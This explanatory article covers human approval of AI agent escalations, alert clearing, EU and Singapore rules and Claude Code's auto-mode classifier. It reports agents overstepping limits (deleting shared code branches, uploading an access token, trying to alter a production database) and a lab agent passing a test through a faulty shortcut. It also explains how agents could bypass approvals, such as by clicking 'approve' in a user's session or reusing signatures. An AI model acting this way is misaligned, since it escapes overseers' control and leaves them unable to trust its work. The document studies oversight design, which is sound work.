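# Human approval of AI agent escalations, and whether AI agents may clear oversight alerts

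## Approving, acknowledging and clearing: what the terms mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as commands, files, payments and messages, over several steps. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent with the same underlying model can search a company's files, run a program, read the result and choose its next action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the difference as one of permission, because agents pursue goals by acting and do not ask before each step. The organisations that run agents still want a say in some of those steps, so they make agents stop and request permission for certain actions, and they run monitoring software that notifies someone when an agent's behaviour looks wrong. Requests and notices take up people's time, and some developers now let a second AI system answer in a person's place.

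Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to tidy the company's production database, the one the live shop runs on. The agent finds a table of old customer addresses, concludes that no program uses it, and proposes to delete it. This proposal leads to an escalation, which is a request that passes a decision from an agent to a person or system with more authority. An hour later, a monitor detects the same agent copying customer data to an address outside the company. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning. The copying leads to an alert, which is a notice from a monitor that something an agent did or is doing needs review.

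### From request to decision

An approval is a decision to let an action run, made before it runs. The process begins with a trigger, usually a rule about the kind of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three levels. Searches and other harmless reads run without a check. If the user can undo an action, such as a change to a file, the agent goes ahead and the user receives a notice. Deleting data, sending money and publishing content must wait for explicit approval, so the agent in the example has to stop. Uncertainty can also be a trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends that agents stop by default and escalate to human reviewers when a situation is unclear.

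The software then holds the action and displays the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. For the table, that means the exact command, the claim that no program uses the data, the number of records and the location of a backup. The agent supplies the reason, so a reviewer who checks nothing else is relying on the agent that requested the approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. For example, an engineer who agreed to "remove unused tables" at nine o'clock has not yet looked at this table.

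*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents on Cloudflare's platform, illustrates the decision step with an expense claim. The program pauses at the approval step, for months if necessary, until someone approves or rejects the claim. The system then stores the approver's name and the time. In the sample code, however, the calling program supplies the name as text, so the record alone does not prove that a person made the decision. That is not enough for a non-delegable approval, which a natural person must give and no AI system may give on that person's behalf. Besides recording a name, a company that wants such approvals has to deny AI systems access to the means of approving.

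Approval requests often go unanswered, and the default on silence is what the system does when nobody answers in time. It can deny the action, pause, pass the request upward or proceed. Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder about an expense claim after four hours, passes the claim to a manager after 24 hours and ends the wait after seven days. Programmers can set the default without noticing. Cloudflare's listing on timeouts checks whether an approval arrived and stops with an error if none did. The simpler listing at the top of the same guide has no such check, so, read literally, it would process an expense that nobody had approved.

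An approval also has a scope. For example, permission to delete one table on Tuesday should not cover deleting a different table on Friday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that if a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit the outdated "allow" decision.

### From alert to clearance

The agent copied customer data without first requesting approval. Perhaps no rule covered the copying, or the agent found a route that the rules did not anticipate. Monitors exist partly for such cases, so an alert can arrive before an action finishes or long after. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the length of the delay matters less than whether someone can still intervene before the result takes effect. The company can cut the connection if the alert arrives during the transfer, but if it arrives the next morning,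 the company can only revoke the agent's access and find out what data left.

Engineers who look after servers already have a routine for handling alerts. PagerDuty's *Incidents*, the manual for a widely used paging service, lists three statuses for an incident: triggered, acknowledged and resolved. Engineers acknowledge the incident, PagerDuty's term for the underlying problem, rather than the individual alert, but the same steps apply to alerts about agents. The service first notifies whoever is on call. If that person does not respond within a set time, it notifies the next person on the list.

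Acknowledging an alert records that a responsible party has seen it and taken it on, but the alert stays open. An acknowledgment deadline is the time within which someone must acknowledge an alert before something else happens, such as paging another person or pausing the agent. In PagerDuty's system, acknowledgment stops the paging, but if nobody resolves the incident before a second time limit expires, it returns to "triggered" and the paging starts again. Rootly's *Incident Lifecycle*, the equivalent manual from another supplier, treats acknowledgment as a timestamp that leaves the incident's status unchanged. Teams use these timestamps to calculate their mean time to acknowledge, which they can improve without investigating the alerts.

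The engineer on call then investigates by reading the agent's logs, looking up the outside address and checking which records the agent copied. If the address belongs to the shop's backup supplier, and a colleague had asked for the copy, the engineer dismisses the alert as unfounded. If nobody recognises the address, the team blocks it, withdraws the agent's credentials, works out whose data has gone and only then marks the alert as resolved. Either way, the engineer has cleared the alert, which means it no longer requires action. Rootly distinguishes between these two outcomes. Its users can cancel an incident only during triage, the initial sorting. Once the response has started, they must use the normal "resolved" route, even if the incident turns out to have had no impact.

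If someone acknowledges the alert and forgets it, the alert returns when the second time limit expires. Clearing it by mistake stops all reminders, so the copying may continue until a new alert appears or somebody reopens the old one. Acknowledgment can still do harm because it silences the pager. An AI system that acknowledged alerts automatically could keep people asleep while data was still leaving the company. How much this matters depends on whether there is a second time limit and how long it is.

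Software can also clear alerts without any judgment. On services with more than 100,000 open incidents, PagerDuty automatically resolves each new incident after 24 hours. It also does not create an incident if nobody is on call when a monitor reports a problem.

### Who might answer

The request to delete the table and the alert about the copying both need an answer, which could come from a person, the agent concerned, another copy of the same model, or a different model.

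The person who approves an escalation may be the user who set the task or someone with no part in it. Agents that ask their own users for approval blur the line between user and overseer, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). For example, an engineer who wants a database cleaned up quickly has a reason to approve the agent's request. People also pay less attention to approval requests as the requests repeat, which is called approval fatigue.

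If the agent concerned answered, it would approve its own request to delete and dismiss the alert about its own copying. Separation of duties forbids this, because whoever performs or requests an action may not approve it. Organisations developed the rule for employees, and applying it to software makes it harder to decide what counts as somebody else.

A company can run many copies of one trained model, each with its own instructions and record of events. One copy can work on the database while another acts as a reviewer agent, an AI system that approves or denies actions proposed by another AI system. The reviewer has a different task and need not see the conversation that led the first copy to its conclusion. But the two copies share all their training, so a flaw in one is probably present in the other. If a misleading web page persuaded the working agent to send data outside, the same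 text might persuade the reviewer.

If the reviewer is a different model from the agent, perhaps one from another company, it has had different training and may make different mistakes. This helps less if the reviewer sees only what the agent chose to report, because both then rely on the same account.

Two measures help to compare these candidates. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through:

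recall = harmful cases caught ÷ all harmful cases

miss rate = 1 − recall

A reviewer that stops 180 of 200 harmful actions has a recall of 90% and a miss rate of 10%. A reviewer that refuses every request has a recall of 100%, so judging a reviewer also requires knowing how many harmless actions it blocks. For someone clearing alerts, a miss is a real problem dismissed as a false alarm.

Companies can combine types of approver. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve actions with high stakes.

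### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation say a human is "in the loop" when they decide each case, and "on the loop" when they watch the system and can intervene. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) suggest that "loop" comes from control theory, where a machine repeatedly measures its state and adjusts itself. They also note that requiring human input at every step creates bottlenecks, while a supervisor who only watches has to keep track of what the system is doing and may trust it too much or too little.

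Baum and Laux define the terms by the person's causal role rather than by a spatial image. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a result without that person. When a human is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. One can tell which applies by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the engineer ignores the request, the table is not deleted, so the engineer is in the loop for the deletion. The copying continues if the engineer ignores the alert, so the engineer is at most on the loop for the copying.

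What the system does when nobody answers therefore determines which arrangement a company has. Baum and Laux contrast a computer that acts only once a person approves with one that gives the person a limited time to veto. Both show the same message and buttons on screen. But if the shop's system deletes the table after ten minutes without an answer, the person has only a veto, however the button is labelled.

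In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a lawyer in the United States Army, would give up the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" because which one applies depends on how one draws the loop. A driver with adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The database engineer is likewise in the loop for the deletion but on the loop for the clean-up as a whole, most of which the agent does without asking. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on the process one chooses, but keep the distinction. That seems workable as long as one names the decision. It is harder to answer DiNapoli's other objection, that the phrases set no minimum standard for the person's involvement, since an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop.

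People can also set limits before the agent starts, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. Whoever wrote the rule that deletions need approval, and whoever set the monitor to look for outside addresses, shaped the outcome without seeing either case.

### Oversight and control

Much official writing calls all of this "human oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how management research and AI policy use the terms "oversight" and "control", and separates the two. In their account, control is operational, with people or technical limits acting before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect problems, repair them or improve incentives. They use "supervision" for both.

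By these definitions, the approval request for the table is control, and the alert about the copying is oversight that can lead to control. Manheim and Homewood discuss almost the same case, in which an anomaly detector runs without continuous human involvement and notifies someone who can then step in. They conclude that oversight can prevent harm only if there is also some means of control. For the shop, that might be the power to cut the agent's connection. Clearing the alert is therefore more than record-keeping, because whoever clears it decides that nobody will use that power.

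Manheim and Homewood also describe when each approach fails. Real-time intervention needs a person who understands the system and can react before the harm occurs. Review after the event works only if someone detects the failure and can reverse or at least limit it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment. The shop can restore a deleted table if it has a backup, but it cannot recall customer addresses that a stranger has already copied.

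The example leaves three questions open. The first is which decisions only a person may make. The second is what should trigger a request or an alert, and how long someone has to respond before the default for silence applies. The third is whether one AI system may clear an alert about another, or may only acknowledge it and leave a person to clear it.

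## Laws and official guidance that require a person to decide

Neither the European Union nor Singapore has a general rule that a person must approve what an AI agent does. EU law does require people to make some decisions, mostly about individuals, such as whether a stranger's face matches a photograph or whether an applicant gets a loan. Singapore relies on official guidance, which recommends human approval for certain actions and leaves companies to decide which. Most of these laws and guidelines allow an AI system to approve at least some actions.

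### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding in every member state. Its human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that sorts job applications would normally be high-risk. The online shop's database agent is not used for any of these purposes, so the Act does not require anyone to approve its deletions.

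Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, Article 14(4) requires that the overseers be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
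- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires the overseer to approve each output before it takes effect. Article 14 would allow a hiring agent to reject applicants without approval for each rejection, as long as a competent person monitored it and could override it. The provider could also add a reviewer agent. An AI system could not be the only overseer, because the article requires oversight by natural persons, but paragraphs 14(1) to (4) do not specify who must approve individual actions.

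Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior employee who is allowed to watch a hiring agent but has no power to stop it would not meet this standard. Deployers that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

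In *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion site, Valente (2026) argues that Article 14 suits software that advises a person who then acts. Agents act first, and a person reviews the result later, if at all. The criticism is partly fair. Being able to stop a running agent is useful, but the power to "reverse the output" is of little use once the agent has sent an email or published a file.

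Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring a human approval that cannot be delegated. It covers remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. For example, a stadium might lawfully use cameras to look for banned supporters. If the system matches a visitor to the list, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, and an algorithm cannot replace either of them.

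The two-person rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the systems covered by the rule are especially likely to be used. Even then, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) forbid police decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on a biometric match. Where the rule applies, the two checks must be separate, but Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows one of the two people to be the system's own operator.

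Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

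### The GDPR and decisions that are human in name only

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

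Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but that intervention may come after the decision has been made.

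Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The Court dealt with a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

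The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also said that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

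The judgment did not settle how carefully a bank employee must review a score before the decision counts as human. But guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, rather than a "token gesture". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff were involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

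These rulings matter for agents whose actions affect individuals. Suppose a reviewer agent recommends which customers a bank should stop serving, and an employee approves 99 out of 100 recommendations. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the recommendation itself might count as the decision. The approval rate alone would not prove this, since a careful employee will often agree with good recommendations. A court would also consider what the employee saw and whether they could refuse. Article 22 does not cover most technical approvals, such as deleting an unused table, because they decide nothing about any particular customer.

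### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the first edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints that require a person's approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether this oversight still works. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

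The framework describes four levels of human involvement. At the most restrictive level, a person directs and approves every step. At the next, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third level, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for example before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. At the least restrictive level, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA does not prohibit any of the four.

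IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, adding advice on automation bias and multi-agent systems, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework remains guidance, and a company breaks no law by ignoring it. But its examples of "unauthorised actions" include an agent that skips a human approval required by company policy.

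Banks and insurers also answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They set out "supervisory expectations" for all financial institutions and all types of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). According to MAS's general description of its rules, breaking its guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well an institution follows them can affect its risk rating.

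The expectations take effect in two phases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an online record of the policy's progress. Those on management oversight and risk assessment systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of each AI system, including human oversight, apply from 7 October 2028. Institutions should apply human oversight in proportion to the risk, with stricter controls for uses such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The press coverage mentions no list of actions that a person must approve. MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

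In July 2026 MAS, together with banks and technology companies, published a separate document on individual agent actions, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) lists four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. The law firm says the checkpoint is automated because agents act faster than people can practically intervene.

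"Auto-execute" means the software lets the action run without asking anyone. A person is involved only if the checkpoint escalates the action, so whoever writes the checkpoint's rules decides which actions people see. SAFR has no legal force. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a prediction of future rules.

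The table compares the rules by their legal force and their effect on an AI approver.

| Rule | Legal force | Effect on an AI approver |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14(1)–(4) and 26(2) | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Leaves open who approves single actions, but people must be able to oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding, from December 2027 | Bars an AI approver for remote biometric matches, with exceptions for some public authorities |
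| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | Requires a person for significant decisions about individuals, with exceptions |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | Recommends a person for high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Leave the matter open, with human oversight in proportion to risk |
| SAFR | None | Allows software to approve some actions and escalates others |

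Outside biometric identification and significant decisions about individuals, a company that wants to reserve approvals for people will usually have to make that rule itself. There are four main arguments for doing so.

### Someone must answer for the decision

A court can fine a company, and an employer can question, retrain or dismiss an employee, but an AI system has no money to pay a fine and no job to lose. If a reviewer agent approves the deletion of the wrong database table, a person or a company has to answer for it. The argument against letting people delegate approval to an agent is that whoever answers for the action should have looked at it beforehand and been able to refuse it.

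Singapore's authorities hold people accountable for AI without concluding that a person must approve every action. *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) notes that the IMDA framework holds humans ultimately accountable. MAS expects each institution to keep an inventory of its AI systems that names the people accountable for them. The Straits Times reports that a bank stays accountable even for AI that another company built and runs. Similarly, a manager who chose a reviewer agent and set its limits could be accountable for its approvals without seeing each one.

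A more serious objection is that a named approver may take the blame without having had any real control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her cases, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, the human operators took the blame, which protected the reputation of the technology and its makers.

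In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies assign to them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use. He proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

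In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) show why overseeing agents is hard. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, can do ordinary laboratory work. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

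The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. Anyone who approved the result based only on the final numbers would have approved a faulty method. But checking the method can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

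They conclude that an overseer must know the system well enough, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide the means to intervene, such as a pause button or a confirmation prompt, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users without the other three conditions risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for an agent's failure. This claim rests more on Elish's work than on the fieldwork, because the laboratory cases are about errors that were hard to find, and nobody in them is blamed for an agent's failure. The researchers were also running tests, with no live action waiting for their approval.

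One reply is to give approvers the control they lack. Article 26(2) of the AI Act already requires authority, training and support, and Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it repeat its work. They also want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility. Laboratory evidence gives this reply some support, because experts with time and full records did find the shortcut. If a company cannot provide those conditions, naming an approver makes it easier to assign blame without helping to catch mistakes.

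### An agent cannot enlarge its own authority

A purchasing clerk who may spend £1,000 cannot authorise an order for £5,000. A colleague with the same limit cannot approve it either, because neither can give authority they do not have. Likewise, if the shop allows its agents to edit tables but not to delete them, a second agent with the same permissions cannot approve a deletion.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, also compares AI agents with employees. He asks why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Banks set limits that portfolio managers cannot change themselves, and an agent with weaker limits would have more freedom than the professional whose work it does.

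A person can delegate the power to approve. The head of purchasing can let a senior clerk approve orders of up to £5,000, and the shop's owner could let a reviewer agent approve deletions of any table that has a recent backup. The agent would not be enlarging its own authority, because a person granted it in advance. Companies also have a financial reason to delegate. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. He argues that each human checkpoint should reduce an identifiable risk, though he accepts that some may still be needed for audit or accountability. MongoDB sells technology for such systems.

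Advance delegation works for situations that someone foresaw. Agents often escalate because they have met one that nobody foresaw, such as a recently backed-up table that a court has ordered the shop to preserve. The reviewer's mandate does not clearly cover that case, and a reviewer that interprets its mandate broadly is enlarging its own authority. The argument therefore supports having people decide on changes to the limits and on requests that fall outside them or might do so. It gives no reason to require a person for routine approvals within limits that a person has set.

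Valente would go further and reserve some actions for the user, even if the user has agreed to delegate them. His "non-delegable core" includes irrevocable payments above a threshold the user sets, binding contracts, irreversible medical decisions, and high-stakes public statements in the user's name. He argues that people define themselves through such choices, and that a user who told an agent to "handle my inbox" did not make the commitments the agent then sends in their name. A user might reply that delegating is also a choice. People already give lawyers and relatives the power to sign contracts for them, and a complete ban would prevent them from giving an AI system that power.

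In a reply to a reader, Valente adds the creation of new agents to the list. He argues that an agent should need explicit permission each time, because the new agent gains the user's authority without knowing the user's intentions. This seems too strict as a general rule, since IMDA describes teams of agents as common and a helper that can only search files poses little danger. A better test would be whether the new agent, alone or together with others, can do anything that the first agent could not. For example, if one agent can read customer addresses and another can send email, together they can leak the addresses, though neither could alone.

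### The approver must be independent

Separation of duties forbids the agent from approving its own request. Review by another model raises a similar concern, because a copy of the same model may share the agent's flaws and a different model may still read the same misleading account. An independent approver should have no stake in the answer and should be able to find facts that the agent did not supply. If the request concerns a data table, for example, a person can call the colleague who created it, look in a paper file or remember that the accounts department uses it once a year.

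Human approvers can be less independent than this suggests, especially if they set the task themselves. A reviewer agent from another company, with its own access to the database logs, might rely less on the first agent's account than a busy engineer does. Valente also describes what he calls "agency laundering", in which the timing of a confirmation prompt, or the way it presents the options, can make refusing impractical, so the user formally approves what the agent has in effect decided. For example, if an agent has spent three hours preparing a data migration and asks for permission at the last step, refusing means throwing the work away.

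Independence therefore depends on an approver's incentives and access to information, and a human approver may have the wrong incentives or too little information. A company can improve both by choosing an approver who does not benefit from the action and giving that person a source of facts other than the agent. Even then, a person has one advantage over an AI reviewer, because text planted on a web page to manipulate language models is unlikely to work on people in the same way. People also have their own weaknesses, including fatigue and deference to a confident explanation. Which kind of reviewer misses more harmful actions has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from independence alone.

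### Affected people need someone to contest the decision with

The last argument is that someone who loses a loan, a job or an account because of an agent's decision needs to be able to explain their circumstances to somebody who can change the result. Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides a right to human intervention for this purpose. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions.

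The right to contest a decision does not by itself require a person to approve it first. Under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, software may refuse a loan and a person may reconsider the refusal on request. For a bank with thousands of applications a day, reviewing only the contested refusals takes far less work than approving every decision. To reconsider a refusal, the reviewer needs to know the reasons for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a telephone company refused someone a €10-a-month contract, the Court of Justice held that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

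How far this objection applies depends on whether the decision can be reversed. A bank can grant a loan within days of refusing it, but winning an appeal months later may not help a family that a landlord turned away. Such cases are a reason to involve a person before the action. Many people also never contest a decision, because they do not know that software made it or lack the time and confidence to object, so a system that relies on complaints will miss some of its errors.

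This argument covers fewer decisions than the others, because nobody outside the company has a reason to contest something like the clean-up of a test database. The argument is strongest for irreversible actions against identifiable people, where Article 22 already provides some protection. Even in those cases, an AI reviewer could help by preparing the file for the person who decides.

### Establishing that a person approved

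If the shop's owner accepts these arguments for one class of action and orders that only a person may approve the deletion of customer records, the deletion software must be able to tell a person's approval from an agent's. A typed name is not enough to distinguish them, as Cloudflare's expense claim showed, and a click on the engineer's computer may not be either. IMDA describes "computer use" agents, which control a computer and its browser and can take any action there that a human can. An agent with access to the engineer's logged-in session could click "approve" itself.

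The first requirement is therefore a credential that the agent does not hold and cannot use. A common solution is a cryptographic key that never leaves a phone or small security device and works only after the owner enters a PIN or provides a fingerprint. When the owner approves a request, the device uses the key to produce a digital signature, a number that other software can check but cannot forge without the key. The company also has to protect the process that registers new devices, because an agent that can reset the engineer's account and enrol its own device could approve requests without the engineer's device.

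The signature must also cover the exact action. If it confirms only that the engineer said yes to something, an agent could obtain it for a harmless command and attach it to a harmful one. The software can prevent this by signing a short digital fingerprint of the request, known as a hash:

signature = Sign(private key, Hash(command, target, expiry time, request number))

Changing even one character of the command changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. The expiry time stops the agent from saving an approval for later, and the request number stops it from using the same approval twice. Before deleting anything, the database software hashes the command it is about to run and checks the result against the signature. The agent must have no other way to access the records, such as an administrator's password in a configuration file, or it can avoid the check.

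Under EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank that has to authenticate an online payment must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and must link the authentication code to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A company could apply the same design to approvals of an AI agent's deletions or messages.

The person has to see the same action that the device signs. Many security keys have no screen, so their owner must trust whatever the computer displays, and an agent that controls the computer could show one command while submitting another. A phone that receives the request directly from the database software avoids this. What the phone should show is harder to decide. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, IMDA recommends concise requests that present the key risk factors and a confidence score, because agents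 can produce very long logs. Passi and Singh similarly favour giving people a few cues that help them recognise a failure, rather than a complete record. A summary written by the agent could mislead the person, so the phone could display the exact command and the number of affected records, both taken from the database, with the agent's explanation labelled as such underneath.

The log should record the exact action, what the approver saw, the credential used to sign, the decision and the time, so that others can see what happened. Article 12(3) of the AI Act similarly requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified each match. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, SAFR includes a tamper-evident, append-only log, which means that software can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving a trace. One way to build such a log is to include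 in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The agent should have no permission to write approval entries, and a copy of the log should be kept on a system that the agent cannot reach.

These measures establish that someone with the right device approved a particular action, but not that the person thought about it or did more than follow an AI assistant's advice. To assess that, a company has to look at the pattern of approvals. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, the draft MAS guidelines called for a record of human interventions and for oversight that takes account of automation bias and decision fatigue. Valente proposes measuring how long people take to approve and whether their approval rate varies between types of action. An engineer who approves every request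 within two seconds, whether it concerns a test file or the customer table, is probably not reading them. A slow approval doesn't prove that the person read the request either, since they may have been away from their desk, so the company would also need to test approvers from time to time with requests they should refuse.

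## Claude Code: human permission prompts compared with an automated check

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic that reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, its default was to ask the user to approve each edit and command. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic defends the change by citing an experiment in which people and the second model judged the same dangerous commands, and the people approved most of them.

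### How people answered the prompts

Under the old default, Claude Code requested approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is an instruction to the operating system, and it can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The user could approve the command, refuse it or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

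Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. Many users had also arranged to see fewer of them. In June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code, so they let almost anything run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

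Skipping the permission prompts had risks. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. It attributes these incidents to agents taking more initiative than the user intended. In March it offered auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the prompts. It acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request.

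### What the second model reviews

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs its checks in a fixed order. It first applies the rules set by the user or the company, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. In auto mode it ignores allow rules so broad that they would let any code run. It then allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, except those on a protected list. Almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier, which acts as a reviewer agent.

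Edits to project files skip the classifier because checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. Programmers can also inspect and undo these edits through version control, software that records every change to the code.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before it decides. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the two together blocked only 0.4%. But the full system also missed more harmful actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

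The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where someone may have planted instructions. This makes the classifier more independent of the agent but leaves it with less information. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the classifier's input may not show whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Like the agent, the classifier is a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 at launch, Sonnet 5 by default in later versions), so it may share some of the agent's flaws.

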